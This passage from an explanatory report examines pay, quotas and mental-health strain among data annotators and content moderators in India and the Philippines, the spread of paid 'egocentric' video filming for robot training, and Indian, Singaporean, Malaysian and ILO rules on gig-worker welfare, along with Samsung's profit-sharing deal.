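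The interviews suggest that annotation can be a good first job for a woman with few alternatives but a poor career. To find out how often this is the case, researchers would have to follow annotators for several years and compare them with similar women in other work.

### How moderators work

Chandran's stories mention content moderation only in passing, and Context published its July 2025 story on moderators more than a year after she left. The detailed evidence on India and the Philippines therefore comes from other people.

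For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators in India. Employers routinely gave them about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, with 15 to 20 seconds for each, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). Moderators also had to be at least 95% accurate while a platform's rules kept changing, the researchers wrote in NRI Affairs' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet*.

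The quota affects what stays online. Tania Chatterjee, who led the study, watched moderators over screen-sharing and saw them pick items they could judge quickly and leave the complicated ones. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and making it less visible took four, so moderators tended to remove posts they could have made less visible instead. As a result, harmful posts that take time to assess can stay up while harmless ones come down. The study's sixteen interviews can't show how often this happens.

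For a larger study, the human rights organisation Equidem interviewed 113 moderators and data labellers in the Philippines, Colombia and Kenya, according to IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025). A frequently quoted workload from the study, 700 to 1,000 cases a shift, comes from a moderator in Colombia, so it isn't a figure for Asia.

Aapti Institute reports Equidem's finding that some workers had to reach 98% or 99% accuracy and could lose bonuses worth 50% to 70% of their total pay if they missed their targets. Equidem also found that some employers in the Philippines cancelled a whole team's days off when one member fell short. This gives colleagues a reason to police one another, which can damage the friendships that help moderators cope.

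Non-disclosure agreements stop moderators from describing exactly what they see, and participants in Aapti's consultations said the agreements also discourage people from talking about their health or working conditions. Vague job titles make the work harder to trace. A Tech Global Institute study of data workers, summarised in *AI Labor in Asia* (Teerakowitkajorn, 2025), found that Asian outsourcing firms use titles such as "process executive". A moderator in Hyderabad told the study's researchers that going to work was like entering a "torture chamber".

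A moderator in the Philippines told Context that their sleep had fallen from seven hours a night to about four. Telus Digital, an outsourcing firm that works for Meta and TikTok, estimated that distressing material makes up less than 5% of what its moderators review. At the Indian quota of 1,500 items a shift, 5% would be 75 distressing items.

Employers offer help, but moderators can't always use it. Fairwork found that Appen's moderators now get ten extra days of paid leave a year, regular mental health checks and a tool that blurs images, though they have to unblur any image they can't judge. Counselling continues for two weeks after a moderator leaves, whereas UNI Global Union recommends at least two years of support. Moderators can ask to move to another project, but many said they had little real choice about which work to accept. Fairwork gave Appen four points out of ten, with none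 for working conditions, although the company made 15 changes during the assessment.

### Work during disasters

Outsourcing clients expect uninterrupted service, and the pressure to provide it can put workers in physical danger. Anita Zhang covered this in the Rest of World story that Chandran shared in January 2026. Other outlets had documented one such case a few months earlier.

After a magnitude 6.9 earthquake hit Cebu in 2025, several outsourcing companies threatened staff with lost pay, discipline or dismissal if they did not keep working, according to Bulatlat's *Right(s) Up* (2025). BIEN Cebu, a network of outsourcing workers, said that at least ten companies had broken labour or safety rules. The trade site Outsource Accelerator reported that workers told the network that managers sent them back to their desks 30 minutes after the quake, during aftershocks and with some emergency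 exits blocked. These workers' allegations concern outsourcing in general and don't show how many annotators or moderators were affected.

### Has AI automated the clickwork?

In March 2023 Aneja gave Khanna and Chandran "a pretty bleak outlook", telling Context that much of the clickwork companies were then outsourcing would be automated. NASSCOM, by contrast, forecast that India would have up to a million annotators by 2030. Reaching a million from about 70,000 in 2023 would require growth of about 46% a year for seven years.

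Moderation supports Aneja's argument most clearly. In 2022 an expert told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), a British non-profit newsroom, that moderating video with AI cost too much. Two years later TikTok said that automated systems removed 80% of the content that broke its rules (TBIJ, 2025). People may still handle the posts that take longest to judge, so the need for moderators may not have fallen by as much. Some jobs also move rather than disappear. When Meta ended a contract with Telus in Barcelona in 2025, 2,000 people were sent home, but Meta told Context that it had transferred the work to other locations.

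The evidence on annotation is less direct. Fairwork wrote in late 2025 that most data preparation and moderation still relied on people, even though automation was advancing. Aapti Institute says companies need people to check synthetic data, the machine-made examples that can replace human-labelled ones. Both describe how companies were working at the time and don't show how long they will need people for these tasks.

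Employment figures don't settle the question either. Fortune reported that call-centre employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to two million, but call-centre work is a different job from data annotation or content moderation. By June 2026, automation was starting to replace tasks at outsourcing firms in India and the Philippines, according to CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026).

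The kind of data that AI companies pay people to produce has changed, and some of it requires expertise. Outlier, a subsidiary of the American data company Scale AI, has advertised $30 to $50 an hour for specialists in biology, Malay or coding in Spanish, according to AFP. Another Scale AI subsidiary, Remotasks, paid labellers around one US cent for some tasks, AFP reported.

Robot developers also want "egocentric data", video of a task from the point of view of the person doing it, so that robots can learn the movements. *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) describes Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a 25-year-old in Chennai who straps a phone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes for 250 rupees (just over $2) an hour. That is more than Anu K earned per hour in 2023, and the filming requires no degree or training in annotation.

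NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) reports that some workers sign up to be filmed for an hourly fee, but many others are made to record themselves. One of them, Shoba Kirubakaran, packs aprons at a textile factory in the southern Indian city of Karur and had been told to wear a camera three times. She learned what the footage was for only when NPR's reporter told her. She earns $90 a month for a six-day week, or roughly 40 cents an hour.

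Kava (2026) reported in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* that the American staffing company Instawork recruited shopkeepers and market vendors in Bengaluru without a written contract. One grocer had worn the camera for five days and been paid for two. Chinese companies are also recruiting people on a large scale to record such data, according to Zhou (2026) in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*, a story for Rest of World, where Chandran oversees coverage of China.

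Aneja was right that machines would take over some of the work, but companies have also created new piecework that pays little and may not last. If the robots work well, the people who trained them could lose other work as well as the filming. That may take longer in India than elsewhere. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute told NPR that employing people there costs less than running robots, and Ravi Shankar, whose company Objectways collects the footage in Karur, agreed. But Objectways also sells to foreign clients, and a factory in Karur could lose orders to robots in a country where electricity is cheaper and more reliable.

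## Calls for regulation and for a share of AI profits

The riders and drivers in Chandran's October 2021 story had seen their counterparts in New York, London and the Netherlands win better terms, and wanted the same. Labour law gives employees a minimum wage, paid leave and injury cover, but platforms called most of these workers contractors or, in India, "partners". Balaji Parthasarathy, who leads Fairwork's research in India, told her that the platforms "have been able to fudge it" and that regulation could define when a worker is an employee.

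### Employee, contractor or something in between

Courts often decide whether gig workers are self-employed by looking at how much control the company has. PRS Legislative Research's *The Karnataka Platform based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Bill, 2025*, a briefing on an Indian state law, compares several countries. In Britain, the Supreme Court found that Uber's drivers were not self-employed, because Uber tightly controls the service. Riders for the food-delivery company Deliveroo lost a similar case because they could send anyone to do a delivery in their place. California instead presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise.

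Deliveroo, which had about 9,000 riders in Singapore in 2021, told Chandran that it favoured more protection for them "as long as this does not compromise their self-employed status". That is a big condition, because self-employed riders get only the protections that a government specifically adds, rather than the whole set of rights that comes with employee status.

Singapore's prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, had called delivery workers "just like employees", and a government advisory committee was considering injury insurance, help with housing and retirement, and negotiating rights. The Platform Workers Act, passed in 2024 and in force since January 2025, is close to what Deliveroo had asked for. It puts drivers and delivery riders in a separate legal category between employees and the self-employed. They get compensation for injuries at work, and both they and the platforms pay into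 the Central Provident Fund, a compulsory savings scheme for housing and retirement. Workers' contributions come out of their earnings, which helps explain why some workers in Chandran's December 2022 story feared a drop in income.

Malaysia's parliament passed a Gig Workers Act in 2025 that adds protections, including social security contributions and a tribunal for disputes, without making gig workers employees. Chandran reported that Chinese regulators had ordered platforms in July 2021 to make sure delivery riders earned more than the minimum wage and had access to insurance.

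### India's petition and its national law

Shaik Salauddin's federation of app-based drivers, which then had about 35,000 members, went to India's Supreme Court in September 2021 to seek social security from Uber, Ola, Zomato and Swiggy. Chandran reported it as the country's first such lawsuit. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Gig Workers' Access to Social Security*, the federation makes two main arguments. The first is that calling drivers "partners" violates their constitutional right to equality, because employees who do similar work get benefits. The second is that low pay without social security amounts to forced labour, which the constitution prohibits.

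In December 2024 the government asked the court to dismiss the case, saying that workers could get benefits by registering on the e-Shram website. The judges asked when the government would bring into force the Code on Social Security, which parliament had passed in 2020 to cover gig workers among others, Supreme Court Observer reported. On 9 April 2026, four and a half years after the federation filed its petition, two judges postponed the case to 7 May, according to a one-line order in the Supreme Court of India's *The Indian Federation of App-Based Transport Workers v. Union of India* (2026).

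The Code finally came into force on 21 November 2025. The government issued the detailed rules on 8 May 2026 and told platforms to connect their systems to e-Shram by 21 June, according to DLA Piper's *India mandates aggregator onboarding to eShram portal to expand social security coverage*. In late October, the government set up a national board to recommend benefits, with a seat for Salauddin's federation.

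But the payments have not started. The government's Press Information Bureau describes platforms as "now required" to pay 1% to 2% of their annual turnover into a social security fund, capped at 5% of what they pay workers. Business Standard's *Gig workers' social security* (2026) reported on 10 November that the government had yet to announce the exact rate or the start date. Workers' benefits also depend on schemes the government has yet to introduce.

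To qualify, a worker must spend at least 90 days a year with one platform or 120 days across several. A rider who works 60 days for one app and 50 for another would not qualify. Nitesh Kumar Das of the Gig Workers Association told Business Standard that health and accident insurance should start on the day a worker registers, because an accident can happen before she reaches the threshold. His proposal makes sense for accident cover in particular. Starting at registration would make less difference to pensions, which build up over years.

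### The state laws

Several Indian states acted before the Code took effect. Rajasthan's 2023 law requires workers and platforms to register, and charges platforms a percentage of the value of each transaction to fund welfare schemes. It does not regulate how platforms end a worker's access to jobs or require platforms to explain their algorithms, according to PRS Legislative Research.

Karnataka, whose capital is Bengaluru, went further in 2025. Its law sets a welfare fee of 1% to 5% of the payout, meaning the amount the platform owes the worker for a job, with the exact rate depending on the type of platform. It also regulates the working relationship:

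- **Deactivation.** A platform must list in the contract the reasons for which it can end a worker's engagement, and give 14 days' notice.
- **Transparency.** Workers must be able to find out how automated systems affect their fares, earnings and ratings.
- **Refusing jobs.** The contract must state that the worker can turn down tasks.
- **Complaints.** A committee within the company hears disputes over pay and termination. If it doesn't report back within 14 days, the case goes to a state welfare board.

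These rules address many of the complaints that Urban Company's beauticians made in 2023. A right to refuse tasks is hard to reconcile with a rule that blocks workers who accept fewer than 70% of them. The notice period would have given someone like Meena, who lost her account after crashing her scooter, two weeks to present her medical records. However, the law lets a company block a worker for missing a target if the contract lists that as a reason, and the company's own committee would be the first to hear her complaint.

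Suppose a passenger pays 200 rupees for a ride and the platform passes 150 rupees to the driver. The table shows what the platform would owe under each system. Rajasthan's Act leaves the rate to the state government, so the first row uses Karnataka's range.

| System | Amount charged | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan's method, at 1%–5% | 200 rupees | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Karnataka, 1%–5% | 150 rupees | 1.50 | 7.50 |
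| Karnataka, if the passenger pays the driver directly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| National Code, 1%–2%, if turnover means the platform's cut | 50 rupees | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| National Code, 1%–2%, if turnover means the whole fare | 200 rupees | 2.00 | 4.00 |

A driver who completes ten such rides a day, 25 days a month, would receive 37,500 rupees before fuel and other costs. Karnataka's fee on those rides would raise between 375 and 1,875 rupees a month for the fund.

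The third row shows a loophole that PRS Legislative Research identified. The ride-hailing apps Rapido and Namma Yatri only match passengers with drivers, and the passenger pays the driver directly, so the platform's payout and its fee are both zero. Uber handles the payment for its cabs but not for its auto-rickshaws, so two drivers on the same app could have different amounts paid on their behalf. Rajasthan's method avoids this problem because it charges the fee on the transaction, which still takes place.

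Telangana's law dates from April 2026, and its rules took effect on 14 November. It makes platforms pay into a welfare fund and aims to protect workers from arbitrary termination, opaque pay and one-sided changes to their contracts, according to Business Standard's *Telangana gig workers' law goes beyond Centre's social security framework* (2026). Urban Company blocked Sheema Parveen in Hyderabad, the state's capital, in 2023.

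### Who pays, and who enforces the rules

A platform can recover a welfare fee by raising fares or paying workers less. At the 5% rate, it could cut the driver's 150-rupee payout to about 143 rupees and spend no more than before, so the driver would be paying for her own insurance. She might still be better off if she was injured, because a shared fund can pay far more than she could have saved from seven rupees a trip. Transparency rules would help her notice the cut but wouldn't prevent it.

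The companies' main concern is how governments calculate the charge. India's labour ministry wants to base national contributions on payouts too, according to Business Standard's *Turnover-linked levy could be fairer for gig workers than payouts* (2026), a report from the Press Trust of India news agency. Analysts and industry sources told the agency that this would be especially hard on ride-hailing companies, which handle many cheap trips. In the table, the driver's 150 rupees is three times the platform's 50-rupee cut, which is why a charge on payouts would be harder on these companies and a charge on turnover could raise much less for workers. Charging each payout also creates a record of who worked and when, which the government needs to apply its 90-day and 120-day rules.

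Karnataka has already had trouble enforcing its law. In May 2026, the state had to send companies notices to set up the complaints committees. The following month, Swiggy, Zepto, Urban Company, Zomato's parent Eternal and others asked the state's High Court to strike down the law, as Siddesh M S reported in *Swiggy, Zepto, others move Karnataka High Court challenging Gig Workers Welfare Act*. The companies argue that parliament has already legislated on social security for gig workers, and that a state can't run a conflicting system.

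On 3 July the court refused to suspend the law but told the platforms to deposit the welfare fee with the court (James, 2026, *Karnataka High Court Refuses To Stay State Gig Workers Act*). It also temporarily barred the state from taking coercive action against them (Siddesh M S, *Gig Workers Act*). Uber later brought its own challenge and received the same temporary protection. The companies' argument is strongest on the fee, because the national Code also charges platforms for social security. It seems weaker on notice periods and algorithms, which the Code's social security schemes don't cover.

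Even without the court case, the penalties are small. The maximum fine is 100,000 rupees, about what the 5% fee would raise in a month from 53 of the drivers in the example. The low fine matters more for the rules on notice and transparency, where a large company could treat it as a business expense, than for the fee, which a company that doesn't pay still owes with 12% annual interest.

The deeper objection is that these laws offer welfare as a substitute for employee status. Salauddin's federation asked the Supreme Court for employees' rights, while the state laws create a fund and let companies call drivers partners. PRS Legislative Research also warns that Karnataka's definition of a gig worker depends mainly on how someone gets the work, so it could include people who are really employees. Supporters of the state laws can reply that a modest benefit now is better than employee status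 after years in court. The federation's case has moved slowly, which supports that reply, but the same companies are now fighting the modest benefit in court too.

### The global treaty

On 12 June 2026 the UN's labour agency, the ILO, adopted the first binding global standards for platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Indonesia voted in favour, the United States and New Zealand voted against, and Bangladesh abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). Negotiators ran out of time to finish a non-binding companion document with detailed guidance.

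The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) is not yet in force. It takes effect 12 months after two countries have ratified it, so June 2027 is the earliest date. It will bind only the countries that ratify it.

When classifying a worker, governments must look mainly at how that person works and gets paid. Valerio De Stefano, a labour lawyer who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, argues that a company therefore can't settle the matter by writing "self-employed" in a contract. In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026), he also reads the wording as allowing, but not requiring, countries to presume that platform workers are employees.

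The treaty gives all platform workers some rights, including the right to organise and bargain collectively. Governments must guarantee the minimum wage to platform workers who are employees, but only have to "give consideration" to extending it to the self-employed, so a country could ratify the treaty and still leave a self-employed rider without a minimum wage.

Under the treaty, a worker who loses her account through an automated decision could ask for a written explanation and a review, and platforms must have "appropriate human involvement". These rules would have helped Parveen, who could not reach anyone at Urban Company through the app. But the treaty prohibits deactivation only on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds, and a low rating is not in itself discriminatory or unlawful. Evidence that a rule disproportionately blocks women could therefore make a legal difference.

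### Do these laws cover annotators and moderators?

Freelance annotators have the best claim under India's Code, which defines platform work broadly enough to include anyone outside traditional employment who uses an online platform to provide a service for payment. Naga Raj, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, appears to fit. He would still need Amazon to report his work, and officials would have to decide what counts as a day of work, since a microworker might spend a night looking for tasks and have none approved.

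Karnataka's law applies to certain services, such as ride-sharing, food delivery, and content and media. It isn't clear that these include annotation. Drivers who label data for Uber may have a stronger case under this law, because it counts payment for any work done through a platform as part of the payout. Singapore's Act covers only ride-hailing and delivery.

Anu K, who has a salaried annotation job in Kerala, is an employee, so ordinary labour law should protect her and gig-work laws generally don't apply. The same is true of moderators on the payroll of an outsourcing firm. Their difficulty is that the technology company that sets the workload is not their employer, and the Indian gig-work laws don't address this.

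Human Rights Watch lists data labelling and content moderation among the jobs that the ILO treaty covers. The treaty does cover people who get such work through a digital labour platform, defined as a company that uses automated systems to organise or facilitate paid work. Governments must also divide responsibility between platforms and any intermediaries. The treaty might not apply to Meta when an Accenture employee moderates Facebook posts, because Meta is Accenture's client and may not count as a labour platform. Under the treaty, the law of the country where the work is done should "preferably" apply, which leaves room for exceptions when an American client hires a worker in India.

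### Samsung and the claim to a share

These laws are all about minimum protections. Chandran's May 2026 Rest of World story with John Popko covered a more ambitious demand, for a share of AI profits. Samsung Electronics, the world's biggest maker of memory chips, had reported record profits during a global shortage. Its union wanted 15% of operating profit to go to bonuses for all workers, including those outside the memory-chip division.

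Nearly 48,000 workers were ready to walk out when Samsung executives tentatively agreed to remove a cap on bonuses and reserve about 10.5% of operating profit for special bonuses in the chip division. The union's leader, Choi Seung-ho, told Rest of World that the formula was transparent and would last for ten years. Samsung's rival SK Hynix had agreed the year before to put 10% of its operating profit into bonuses.

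Before the deal, Kim Yong-beom, the South Korean president's policy chief, proposed going further with a "citizen's dividend" that would distribute part of the excess profits from AI among the country's 52 million people. Kim argued that it would help keep society stable and reduce the cost of the economic changes that AI brings.

Adrian Brown, who runs the Windfall Trust, a think tank on AI's economic disruption, applied the argument to the whole industry. He said AI depends on public research, government-backed infrastructure and many kinds of labour, including making chips, labelling data and moderating content. Most of the rewards go to a few companies and their investors, while many more people bear the costs and risks. Brown expects workers around the world to start claiming "a rightful share, grounded in contribution".

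One could object that annotators and chip workers have already been paid for their contribution. Brown could answer that pay often reflects how easily a company can replace someone rather than how much it needs the work. That is a reasonable answer, but he doesn't explain how to calculate anyone's share. If public researchers, chip workers, annotators and taxpayers all contributed, a government or union still has to decide how much each should get.

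The Samsung deal suggests that, in practice, workers' share of AI profits depends more on their bargaining power than on their contribution. Chip workers had a single employer with record profits, a large union and a product in short supply, so a strike would have been expensive. The union had asked for a share for everyone, but the special bonuses went to the chip division. If workers elsewhere in Samsung could not get equal terms, annotators in another country have much less chance of bargaining for them successfully.

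Annotators have almost none of the chip workers' advantages. They are spread across many countries, contractors and microwork sites, and their direct employer is often a small firm with thin margins. If the staff at Infolks went on strike, the firm could not hand over profits that its clients had made, and the clients could send the work elsewhere. Meta's transfer of moderation work from Barcelona shows how easily a technology company can do this. Some specialists, such as the biologists Outlier recruits, may be harder to replace, but they need help less than other annotators do.

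Rest of World reported that Kenyan annotators formed an association in 2025 to demand fair pay and conditions. These demands are more achievable than a share of profits, because an outsourcing firm can raise wages or pay for overtime without its client agreeing to a new kind of bonus. An association could also deter clients from moving the work, but only if it coordinated with annotators in other countries.

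Voice actors are forming unions to demand payment when companies use their recordings to train AI. Their bargaining power comes from their recognisable voices, which are harder to replace than an annotator's work labelling pedestrians in images. Hollywood actors want a "Tilly tax", named after the AI-generated performer Tilly Norwood, on the use of such performers, with the money going to benefits for human actors.

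A tax or levy doesn't depend on workers' ability to strike, so it suits annotators better than a Samsung-style deal. But South Korea's proposed dividend would go to people in South Korea, not to annotators in Kerala or Nairobi. A welfare fee like Karnataka's could reach Indian annotators if the state extended it to their work, though it would be based on their low pay rather than their clients' profits. On Dinesh Raj's $10 to $30 a day, a 5% fee would raise between 50 cents and $1.50 a day.
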